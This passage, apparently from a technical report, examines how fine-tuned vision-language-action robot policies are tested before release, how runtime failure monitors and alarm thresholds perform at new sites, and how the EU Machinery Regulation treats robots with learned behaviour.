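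The LIBERO experiments produced both of the last two outcomes. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot grasped at where it normally stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* describes this as a double fault, in which high-scoring models fail to respond when the meaning of a task changes, yet break down when something trivial in the scene changes. A breakdown is easy to notice, but a wrong choice of object is harder to spot because a robot carrying the wrong bottle moves as smoothly as one carrying the right one.

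A policy with a higher success rate can therefore be more dangerous. For example, one policy might deliver the right bottle in 70% of attempts, stop in 28% and deliver a wrong one in 2%, while another delivers the right bottle in 90% and a wrong one in 10%. Over 1,000 attempts, the second policy would complete 200 more orders but hand out 100 wrong bottles instead of 20.

Most of the tests under changed conditions do not count these outcomes separately. Grover and colleagues report success rates and mention that the plainly fine-tuned YAM tended to fail after opening the box, but they do not say whether it missed the object, dropped it or stopped moving. Zheng and colleagues train the failure head on all failed attempts alike, so a near miss counts as much as a crushed object. Giving dangerous failures more weight would require someone to label them first. LIBERO-MOR uses LIBERO's original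 success check. Zhou and colleagues and Fei and colleagues describe wrong actions in individual attempts, but their main tables contain only success rates. Figure's trial sensibly counted an attempt as a failure if a person intervened for safety, but the 56% doesn't distinguish those attempts from ones that left a towel with one crooked corner.

Researchers kept better records in two of the experiments on forgetting. Garg and colleagues recorded what the robot did instead of the requested push, and Dalal and colleagues counted how often their robot took the wrong mug. Managers can use these records to judge how serious it would be for a robot to take the wrong mug or bottle at their site.

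They have to make that judgement again for each site, since a movement that is harmless in one place can be harmful in another. For example, a robot that reaches for a box that is no longer there does no damage in a simulator, but at a packing table it may grab a colleague's hand.

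## Testing a fine-tuned robot before release

A company that has fine-tuned a robot model must decide, from a limited number of test attempts, whether to put it to work. Toyota Research Institute has studied how to make such tests trustworthy. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose models fine-tuned for one task with policies trained on that task alone, using 1,800 attempts with physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. They warn that the results in many robotics papers may be noise because the researchers ran too few tests.

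### Blind trials at Toyota

The team pretrained a general model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then fine-tuned a copy for each test task. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design from scratch on that task's demonstrations. The physical robots had two arms mounted at a table, and the tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the middle of the table to coring and slicing an apple. Each policy attempted each task 50 times per condition on the physical robots and about 200 times in simulation.

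The people running the physical tests did not know which policy was controlling the robot. They also decided when an attempt had gone on too long, and if they had known, they might have given a favoured policy a little more time. The team grouped the attempts into bundles in which every policy tried the same starting arrangement once, in random order, so a change in daylight would affect all of them about equally. Testers recreated the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. Other people rechecked about 27% of the recorded attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

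Across all tasks, the fine-tuned general models succeeded more often than the single-task policies, and the advantage was clearest when test conditions differed from those in training. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model was clearly better at three in familiar conditions and at ten after the team changed conditions such as lighting, textures and camera positions. Tests on physical robots gave more limited evidence. The fine-tuned model was clearly better at two of three tasks in familiar conditions, and in two of five comparisons with unfamiliar objects or at a different robot station.

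Pretraining also let the fine-tuned models match the single-task policies with a third to a fifth of the demonstrations. On one physical task, setting a breakfast tray, a general model fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations (about 34) completed more of the steps than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

One task was an exception to the averages. In simulation, the fine-tuned model turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of attempts, compared with 68.5% for the single-task policy. In 89 of the fine-tuned model's 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. This fault did not appear under the changed conditions, so a company can't assume that a policy does best in the setting it was trained for.

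A company would need to know before release how much performance varies between fine-tuning runs and how often the robot behaves dangerously, but the study reports neither. Its confidence levels apply to the particular weights the team tested, and fine-tuning again on the same data would produce a somewhat different policy. The testers stopped any attempt in which the robot behaved dangerously, but the success rates count those attempts as ordinary failures.

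Toyota's first model had only a small language component. A follow-up study of vision-language-action models, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 physical attempts. Adding ordinary image-and-text data, or recordings from other kinds of robot, substantially improved results under distribution shift. Adding robot movements coded as discrete tokens had no statistically significant benefit. In April 2026, Toyota released the outcome of every attempt behind the first study's comparisons, so other researchers can redo the statistics.

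### How much 20 attempts can show

Most teams test far less. *Imagine the Future, Internalize the Gist* (2026) tested three policies on picking up a screwdriver and putting it in a target location, with 16 attempts each. The policies succeeded 10, 9 and 8 times (62.5%, 56.2% and 50.0%), and the paper treats these results as evidence that its method improves manipulation.

A confidence interval shows how far the true success rate could plausibly be from the observed one. The Wilson interval works well for small tests. For n attempts with an observed success rate p̂, its two ends are

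(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If one policy succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. If another succeeds in 12 of 20, it runs from 39% to 78%. The two policies are therefore not clearly different, although 80% against 60% looks like a large gap. If they were in fact equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test).

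With Toyota's 50 attempts per policy, the same success rates give narrower intervals of 67–89% for 40 successes and 46–72% for 30. These intervals still overlap, but a standard test of the difference gives p = 0.03, so overlapping intervals do not prove that two policies are equal. Barreiros and colleagues therefore tested the differences directly. They also set a stricter threshold when they compared more policies, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Three policies make three pairs, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the 0.03 in this example would no longer be significant.

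Pass marks are also unreliable when a policy is tested only a few times. With a threshold like the 70% Siemens required between rounds, a policy could pass with 14 successes in 20 attempts even if its true success rate was as low as 48%.

Even a well-measured ranking of models may hold only for the tasks tested. In *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 65 of 90 attempts on one set of physical tasks and GR00T N1.7 in 56, a gap that could be due to chance. On a second set, which the paper presents as cross-platform evidence, GR00T N1.7 led by 88% to 79%. A buyer choosing between the two would need to test both on the job the robot will do.

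### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end without a single failure, and the useful number is then the highest failure rate that the result still allows. If a robot fails with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

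By the statistical rule of three, AGIBOT's April run of 2,283 tasks, if it really was flawless, is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/2,283, or 0.13%. A robot with that rate would fail about three times in a run of the same length. Testing for rare, serious harms takes many more tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone in fewer than one task in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 tasks without an injury, or about 131 runs as long as AGIBOT's.

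The rule assumes independent attempts, but repeated tasks at one station are not independent because the robot works all day under the same lamps, with the same camera mount and the same batch of products. If glare from low winter sun obscures the camera's view, a summer test will not reveal the problem, however many tasks it includes, and many attempts in a row may fail when winter comes.

Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent attempts the data are worth. For n attempts in groups of m, the number is

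n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a company runs ten shifts of 200 attempts and ρ is only 0.05. The 2,000 attempts are then worth about 183 independent ones. A clean record would allow a failure rate of about 1.6%, rather than 0.15%. This is a rough guide, because a record without failures gives no way to estimate ρ.

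No such correction helps predict how the robot will perform at a second station. If the camera there hangs two centimetres lower, the robot could fail every time, and the first station's 2,283 tasks would not reveal it. Barreiros and colleagues addressed this by running some tests at stations that had supplied none of the fine-tuning demonstrations for the task. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a physical test kit built around a light box, labels a result only as "in-domain" if researchers tested the policy in the same box where they recorded its demonstrations.

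### A virtual shop

Simulation makes it easy to change the station. *RoboBenchMart* (2025) describes a simulated dark store, a small warehouse where staff pack online grocery orders. A program arranges shelves and fridges in a new layout, keeps the aisles wide enough to pass through, and stocks the shelves from a set of 370 product models. It also varies the walls, floors and ceilings.

The developers fine-tuned four general models on 2,976 demonstrations, all produced by a motion planner. They then ran 100 attempts for each combination of task, product, and shelf or fridge. An attempt at moving a product counted as a success only if the robot left the neighbouring products undisturbed, so the score includes some of the damage that simpler tests ignore. π0.5 did best overall:

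| Task | Familiar shop | New layout and textures | New layout, textures and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf to basket | 55% | 31% | 5% |
| One shelf to another | 56% | 27% | 21% |
| Floor to shelf | 21% | 4% | 3% |
| Opening a fridge | 56% | 49% | not applicable |
| Closing a fridge | 91% | 78% | not applicable |

The model had already handled the "new" products in other tasks, though not in this one, so unfamiliar packaging does not explain the fall from 55% to 5%. In a sample of π0.5's failed attempts, half failed at the grasp, and in another 20% the robot reached for the wrong product. The other three models, Octo, SmolVLA and π0, almost never succeeded with new products.

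All four models scored zero when they had to collect three products in a row or fetch one from a closed fridge, even though a separate program gave them one step at a time. At 55% per product, three independent picks would all succeed about 17% of the time. The zero on the three-product task suggests that the robot finished one pick in a position from which it could not start the next, or that it almost always failed to pick one of the three products.

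These are older models, and newer ones may do better. But the virtual shop is in some ways easier than a real one, because it has no soft packages and the gaps between products are wide enough for the simulated robot's gripper. If a policy failed there, developers would need a good explanation before trying it in a real shop. Even a policy that passed would still need testing on soft packages, such as bags of chips.

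Simulation can also mislead in the other direction. Barreiros and colleagues ran the kiwi task in simulation and on a physical robot, and the last column shows how the physical robot would have scored under the simulation's time limit.

| Policy | Simulation | Physical robot | Physical robot, simulation's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| General, without fine-tuning | 2% | 20% | 4% |
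| General, fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |

A company relying on the simulation would have preferred the single-task policy, but on the physical robot that policy succeeded about half as often as the fine-tuned one. The time limit explains only part of the gap. With the fine-tuned policy, the simulated robot often stood still at the start or did a different task, but the physical robot hardly paused. The team has not fully explained the difference.

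### Testing inside a video model

A conventional simulator needs a 3D model of every object and physical rules for how each one moves. Google DeepMind has tried using a video-generating model instead. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the company's Veo 2 video model on robot recordings. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's next planned poses, and generates the images four cameras would record. The policy uses these images to plan its next movement, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

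To test a new condition, the team uses an image-editing model to change the first picture, for example by adding a toy or laying a coloured cloth behind the objects. Nobody has to buy the object or build the scene. For the study, however, the team did build matching scenes so it could compare the predictions with real attempts. It ran more than 1,600 attempts on physical two-armed robots, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks.

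The comparison used the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual success rates, and a second measure called mean maximum rank violation, which shows how badly the simulator misorders policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other policy that the simulator put in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences across all policies, so a score of zero means the order is perfect. Suppose three policies really succeed in 70%, 60% and 30% of attempts, and the simulator predicts 40%, 45% and 10%. The simulator has swapped the first two, whose real success rates differ by 0.10, so the score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07.

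For the best policy, the team compared four kinds of change. The simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, though a correlation based on so few conditions is uncertain. The simulator also ranked the eight versions well in familiar scenes, but it was worse at telling them apart when they had to handle unfamiliar objects, because all of them did badly.

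The simulator's predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, so it can't yet support a claim such as "this robot succeeds in 95% of attempts". It is still useful for choosing between two versions of a policy, or for finding out which change at a new site is likely to cause trouble.

Its safety tests go further than most physical tests could. The team generated tabletop scenes containing a hazard and kept only those in which neither the image nor the instruction alone revealed the danger. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on a computer, because a separate filter could refuse those without running the policy. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the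 physical robot did the same.

That is strong evidence that the dangers were real and not artifacts of the video model. But the paper only gives examples. It doesn't report how many predicted dangers failed to appear on the robot, or how many real ones the videos missed. The number of missed dangers matters more for a release decision, and the simulator's known faults make it hard to guess. Veo sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere, and it poorly simulates contact between the gripper and small objects, which would cause many of the injuries and breakages. Eight seconds is also too short for most jobs; the Siemens demonstrations averaged about 14 seconds.

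### Good scores and a stalled arm

Developers often start by checking how well a model predicts recorded movements. This is easier than testing in a simulator but much less informative, because the policy never acts. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), two engineers at Luqia Technologies in Montreal, found this out when they tried to get OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT working on a UR5e industrial arm. For *Vision-Language-Action Models*, they recorded six sets of 30 to 120 demonstrations, mostly of simple jobs such as putting an apple in a pot.

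Without fine-tuning, OpenVLA moved the arm steadily in one direction and then stalled. Moving the objects made no visible difference to its path. During fine-tuning, the model's accuracy at predicting the recorded actions quickly reached 100%. But training went about as well when the engineers replaced the camera images with black ones, so the high accuracy did not show that the model was using the images.

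OpenVLA's only inputs were the image and the instruction. If every image is black, it cannot tell the start of a movement from the end, so it should not be able to predict a varied recording perfectly. An error in the data or the training code therefore seems at least as likely as a weakness in the model. In either case, the test with black images revealed a fault that was not visible in the accuracy score. The test takes one extra training run, and any company could do it before a robot moves.

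OpenVLA-OFT trained more normally and predicted smooth movements one step at a time. When each predicted movement determined the next input, the model's path drifted steadily away from the demonstration. Small errors grow in the same way in Ross and Bagnell's analysis. A much simpler imitation network trained on the same data drifted less.

Hochedel and Lalonde blame the whole chain from recording to control, including coordinate systems, timing and image processing, more than the size or quality of the model. Their evidence is mixed, since the simpler network performed better with the same recordings. They also report no success rates, and both VLAs are old. Newer models transfer better, but a gap remains. The model in *VISTA* (2026) succeeded in 81% of simulated attempts and about 60% on 20 physical tasks. The simulated and physical tasks were different, so the drop is only a rough guide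 to the gap, but VISTA beat LingBot-VLA in both settings.

### What to vary before moving to a new workplace

A test supports a claim about a new workplace only if it varies the things that will be different there. For a robot moving from one shop to another, these are the products, the shelf layout, the lighting, the camera height, the wording of requests and the people in the aisle. Testers should change these one at a time to find the cause of a failure, and then together, because their effects can compound. They should also keep some products and layouts hidden from the engineers who fine-tune the model. Otherwise the engineers will keep recording demonstrations with the test products and layouts until the robot passes, and the test won't show how it handles unfamiliar ones.

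The number of sites matters as much as the number of attempts. If a robot passes at ten randomly chosen shops, the same reasoning as for clean attempts gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar shops where it would fail (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so few trials). The robot would have to pass at 59 shops to bring that bound below 5%. Two hundred attempts spread over 20 shops are therefore much better evidence about the next shop than 200 attempts at one shop, although ten attempts per shop would miss most rare faults. These figures apply only to shops like those in the sample.

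Testers should count dangerous events separately. They can test for these events with mannequins and harmless props, starting some attempts in the middle of a task, and then apply the rule of three to contacts alone. If 300 attempts with a mannequin in reach end without contact, the contact rate in that situation could still be as high as 1%.

Testing is harder when a company fine-tunes again at every site, because it can't rely on 59 passes with earlier policies. It would have to test its whole procedure instead, by collecting demonstrations, fine-tuning and running the same fixed test at each of several sites. If the procedure produced a safe policy at nine sites and a dangerous one at the tenth, every new site would need its own full test before the robot started work.

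## Detecting failure while the robot is working

No test before release can include every lamp, product and customer a robot will encounter, so engineers can add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot as it works and raises an alarm or stops it when failure looks likely. But they have to set up the monitor with data from particular settings, so it too can become unreliable at a new site. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prevent this by training a monitor on altered scenes and instructions. Their monitor detected failures better than the method it builds on, but at a strict setting it still missed most failures with one policy on a physical arm.

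### A risk score from the model's activations

While a VLA computes a movement, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) noticed in *SAFE* that failing attempts at different simulated tasks often produced similar activations in the last layer. In one attempt, the activations looked normal until the robot dropped a pot, and then resembled those from other failed attempts.

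The team trained a small classifier to turn the activations into a risk score. One version computes a number between 0 and 1 at each time step and adds the numbers up:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here eₜ is the list of activations at step t, g is a two-layer network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. If the first ten steps add 0.1 each, the score is 1.0. If the robot then drops the pot and the next five steps add 0.9 each, the score rises to 5.5.

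The VLA doesn't change, and the classifier takes less than a millisecond per prediction. It learns from successful and failed attempts. Labelling takes little work because people only label how each attempt ended, not when it went wrong. But these labels have the same weakness as the reward in the 16-robot experiment, because an attempt still counts as a success if the arm bumps someone and then finishes the job.

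Gu and colleagues also tested SAFE on a physical arm controlled by π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. They recorded 30 successes and 30 failures at each of 13 tasks. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 on tasks in its training data and 0.64 on tasks left out of training. Guessing gives 0.5, so the classifier lost most of its advantage over guessing when the task changed, even on the same robot.

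### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses scores from successful attempts to limit the rate of false alarms. Because scores change during an attempt, the threshold at each moment is the average score of successful attempts at that point, plus a margin.

Suppose a company already has this average curve and records 99 more successful attempts. For each one, it notes the furthest the score rose above the curve, then sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest. To allow false alarms in 5% of successful attempts (α = 0.05), it picks the result in position

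k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

where n is 99 and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 95th smallest result is 0.30, the alarm goes off whenever a score is more than 0.30 above the curve.

The next successful attempt brings the total to 100. If the 100 attempts are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new attempt's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only places 96 to 100 trigger the alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever distribution the scores follow.

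The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 attempts the company might have recorded. For any one set, the rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. The calculation also uses only successes, so it doesn't limit how many failures the classifier misses. A classifier that produced random scores would meet the 5% limit but miss about 95% of failures.

### When the robot moves to a new site

Attempts at a new site are usually not exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the 70th smallest result at the old site was 0.20, and brighter lamps at the new site add 0.10 to every score. Every successful attempt that would have risen more than 0.20 above the curve now rises more than 0.30 and sets off an alarm, so the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to about 30%. If the lamps instead lowered every score by 0.10, false alarms would become rarer, but the monitor would miss more failures.

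Both SAFE and a similar monitor raised false alarms more often than intended on unfamiliar tasks. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a SAFE-style monitor for 5% false alarms and measured an average of 26.5% on tasks held out from its training.

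A company can recalibrate at the new site. For a 5% limit, it needs at least 19 successful attempts there, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score among them. If the company also fine-tunes the policy for the new site, the activations change, so it would probably have to retrain the classifier too.

### Training on altered scenes

SAFECAST prepares the monitor for changes before the move. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues added objects unrelated to the task or reworded the instruction with ChatGPT. On a physical arm, they also changed backgrounds, introduced unfamiliar objects and combined visual changes with new wording. They ran the unchanged policy in each altered scene and recorded whether it succeeded. They added these attempts to both the classifier's training data and the data for setting the threshold.

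The tests used scenes with larger changes, including new tasks, different lighting and new starting poses for the physical arm. The table shows F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) with the share of failures detected (R) as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect monitor scores 1. Each figure is an average over settings of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every attempt |
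|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four cases, but with π0 on the physical arm, a detector that raised an alarm on every attempt would have scored higher than SAFECAST. It would have scored well because about 58% of those attempts failed, but it would be useless in practice because it would interrupt every successful attempt.

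Averaging over α also includes settings that no workplace would accept, such as allowing alarms in 90% of successful attempts. At α = 0.1, the F1 scores for π0 on the physical arm were only 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST. If their alarms were at least as accurate as random ones, SAFE detected about one failure in ten and SAFECAST about one in five. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.69 at the same setting, so it detected at least half of the failures.

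The physical tests had little data for calibration. For π0, the team had 14 successful attempts in familiar scenes and nine in altered ones. Even if all 23 were exchangeable with later attempts, conformal calibration could not guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 24, or about 4%. Simulation can make up for part of the shortage. A classifier trained in simulation and calibrated on physical attempts had an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one that used only physical attempts.

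More kinds of alteration did not reliably help. The monitor generally did worse when the team trained on new lighting, table textures and sentence structures than with the original added objects and paraphrases. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still get worse under changes they did not include, and that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee. That guarantee would require the new site to resemble a random draw from the altered scenes.

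### Warning signs before OpenVLA fails

SAFE and SAFECAST predict how an attempt will end. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, asked whether activations also show that failure is close. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then tested how well different signals picked out the last 15 steps before a recorded failure.

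A simple classifier on the activations of a single layer reached an AUC of 0.97 at layer 16, 0.95 at layer 8 and 0.80 at layer 10. A measure of unstable movement, based on how much OpenVLA's predicted actions differed between slightly shifted copies of the same image, scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The activations evidently contained information that this measure did not.

The AUC of 0.97 probably overstates how well the classifier would work in a new workplace, because it was trained and tested on the same tasks with the same starting arrangements. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, and did not retrain the classifier, the AUC fell to 0.69. The failure times are also rough, because a program recorded them using simple rules and nobody checked them.

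LIBERO normally runs at 20 steps a second, so the fifteen-step window lasts only three quarters of a second. In tests where an alarm briefly paused the robot, warnings came an average of 182 steps, or about nine seconds, before failure. But each attempt had about ten warnings, so some would have come early by chance.

Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of the steps in normal scenes scored above it. They call it a "calibration rule, not a safety guarantee" because conformal guarantees need exchangeable data, whereas consecutive steps in an attempt depend on each other and conditions in use may differ from those during calibration. The 5% also applies to steps, while SAFE's limit applies to whole attempts, so an attempt with hundreds of steps can produce several false warnings. Even with normal images, the layer-16 classifier gave 3.3 warnings per attempt, though some may have been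 justified, since 43% of those attempts failed.

### Failures that look normal to the monitor

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm if the activations are too far from those in the fine-tuning data, or if the policy keeps changing its plan. It detects a change of plan by comparing the unused end of one action chunk with the start of the next. This differs from the measure that failed for Mahato and Ren, which compared predictions for a single moment.

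The team tested the monitor with π0.5 on six physical tasks. They scored its timing from 0 (an alarm at the start of a failed attempt) to 1 (a missed failure). Averaged over a range of alarm settings, the scores varied from 0.10 for a precise stacking task to 0.49 for a task with cups. The monitor added only about one millisecond to each prediction.

The monitor can miss failures in which both the activations and the plan stay consistent, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores an instruction. The pharmacy robot that smoothly delivers the wrong bottle could be an example. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is doing the right task. They also warn against relying on the monitor alone for safety near people.

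Comparing chunks also depends on how the robot executes them. The Kuavo humanoid carries out every chunk in full, which leaves no unused end to compare with the next chunk. Real-time chunking, which Siemens used, makes each new chunk agree with the old one, so it may hide a change of plan.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested what happens after an alarm. They saved the state of the simulator at many points during each attempt, then returned to each point and tried different responses, including letting the policy continue and running a scripted recovery. In the recovery, the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and moved back before the policy resumed. They ran 128,340 of these continuations.

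OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 attempts in scenes with altered conditions. Only 14 of these had any point from which continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34. But recovery made no difference for π0.5 (25 of 55 failures), and when OpenVLA-OFT's movements had extra noise, it reduced the number from 51 to 41 of 87. Responding to an alarm can therefore make things worse.

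Many alarms also came too late. In the 14 failures, continuing was promising only until a median of step 44 out of 220. A monitor that checked how long the hand had gone without moving raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

The team also calculated when it pays to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures detected, S the saving from stopping a failed attempt early, and F the cost of interrupting a success. Stopping pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

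f* = p·d·S / ((1 − p)·F)

The team assumed that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 would fail, and the hand-movement monitor would detect 121 of them. Each detection would save about 0.09 of the time a reset takes, for a total of 10.8 resets. Each false alarm would waste the time of about 1.24 resets, so about nine false alarms among the 863 successes, a rate of 1%, would cancel the savings. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, which would mean about 63 false alarms. Even if a detector caught every failure immediately, a false-alarm rate of about 3% would cancel the time it saved.

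This is a strong argument against stopping a robot for every alarm when failures only waste time, but it is much weaker when they cause damage. Every failure in the study was a timeout, and the formula omits broken goods and injuries. If each detection also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the tolerable rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using.

More attempts fail when a robot moves to a new site, so each alarm is more likely to be right and the company can tolerate more false ones. In a test where 34% of attempts failed, the SAFE-style monitor did reduce the total cost slightly. But the false-alarm rate may also rise, which would have the opposite effect, so the company has to measure both the failure rate and the false-alarm rate at the new site.

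### When stopping is dangerous

An arm that stops above an empty table usually loses only time. An arm that stops while holding a crate has to keep its grip, which requires power on many machines, or put the crate down somewhere. The scripted recovery in the simulator lowered the object for six steps and then let go without checking what was underneath, which on a shop floor could be someone's foot.

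A legged robot also has to keep its balance. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, a manual for one such robot, tells users to allow about one metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground. The emergency button disables active control, and the robot may then sink to the floor. The manual therefore reserves the button for real emergencies and warns that repeated unnecessary use can add risk. A failure monitor that triggered the same stop several times an hour would therefore be hazardous.

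*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a more selective response. A network estimates whether the robot can come to a safe stop from its current position and movement. If it can, a trained stopping policy takes over; otherwise, the joints go into damping, which resists movement but doesn't keep the robot upright. This could reduce falls, but the network that makes the estimate is also trained, so it may be wrong on a different floor or with a heavier load.

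### Asking for help and handing over

The safest time for a robot to ask for help is before it starts to move. In one simulated test with π0-FAST, SAFE predicted 40% of failures after the first time step. At that point the classifier had little information beyond the starting scene, so a person could have rearranged the objects or given the job to someone else without taking over a moving arm.

In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026), a second model makes the first attempt to help the robot. It rewords the instruction as the robot works, but only if the first camera image suggests that rewording will improve the result. The researchers used conformal calibration on altered scenes to limit how often the model rewords an instruction when that would do harm. Rewording avoids a sudden stop, but it can't give the robot a skill it lacks.

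Handing over mid-task is harder, because the person has to understand the scene and take control before the situation gets worse. Three quarters of a second is too short for that, but nine seconds might be enough for someone already watching. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain time by predicting an action's consequences before the robot carries it out. Seligmann and colleagues and Rajaprakash and colleagues both propose handover to a person as a next step, but neither group tested it, so it is unknown how many of the detected failures a person could have prevented.

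As with patrol robots, false alarms take up the operator's time. The eight robots at the tablet factory did about 1,000 tasks an hour. If a monitor raised false alarms on 5% of them, an operator would get about 50 an hour. At the factory's reported failure rate, a real failure would occur about once every ten hours. The SAFE-style monitor had a false alarm rate of 26.5% on unfamiliar tasks, which would mean about 270 false alarms an hour, or one every 13 seconds.

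## Safety rules for robots whose behaviour is retrained

Safety law and engineering standards start with separate functions that limit what the robot can do, whatever its policy commands. A monitor that misses most failures can't be relied on to keep the robot's arm away from people.

The main law in Europe will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the regulation's health and safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. If a customer later fine-tunes a robot, the manufacturer usually remains responsible and nobody has to repeat the assessment, unless the new behaviour requires new protective equipment.

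### Which learned systems need an outside assessment

The strictest procedure applies to machine learning in safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes near, but not to its use in tasks like choosing where to put a bag of chips. The regulation's list of high-risk products includes "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such a system built in. These products must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. It can examine a sample machine, approve the maker's quality system, or inspect each machine. If the system is built into a robot, only that system needs this assessment.

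A company whose robot learns its movements but has conventional stop and speed functions can therefore generally assess the robot itself.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, takes the term to cover any trained network in a safety function, even one whose weights no longer change. The law's preamble suggests a narrower reading, since it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes programmed functions. It is not clear that this exemption covers a frozen network, which can't learn while in use but whose responses nobody programmed individually. Intertek would gain business from the broad reading, but the preamble also gives that reading some support. It justifies outside assessment partly by the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data, and freezing the weights changes neither.

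Official guidance may not end the dispute. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), experts were still drafting a guide in April, and it will not be binding. Four industry associations had asked to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months, partly because the provisions were unclear. They dropped the request in early 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. European trade unions had opposed the delay, arguing that outside assessment is crucial for machines that use AI to protect people.

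The regulation also limits how robots may keep learning. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. A fleet like AGIBOT's 16 robots could keep learning better grasps, but the learning must not be able to raise a speed limit or shorten the distance at which an arm stops.

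### A shop fine-tunes its robot

Suppose a shop buys a shelf-stocking robot in 2027 and fine-tunes it on recordings of its own shelves. The shop takes on the manufacturer's duties only if it has made a "substantial modification", which requires all of the following:

- The change comes after the robot's sale or first use. It can be physical or digital, so fine-tuning counts.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
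- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The robot then needs guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

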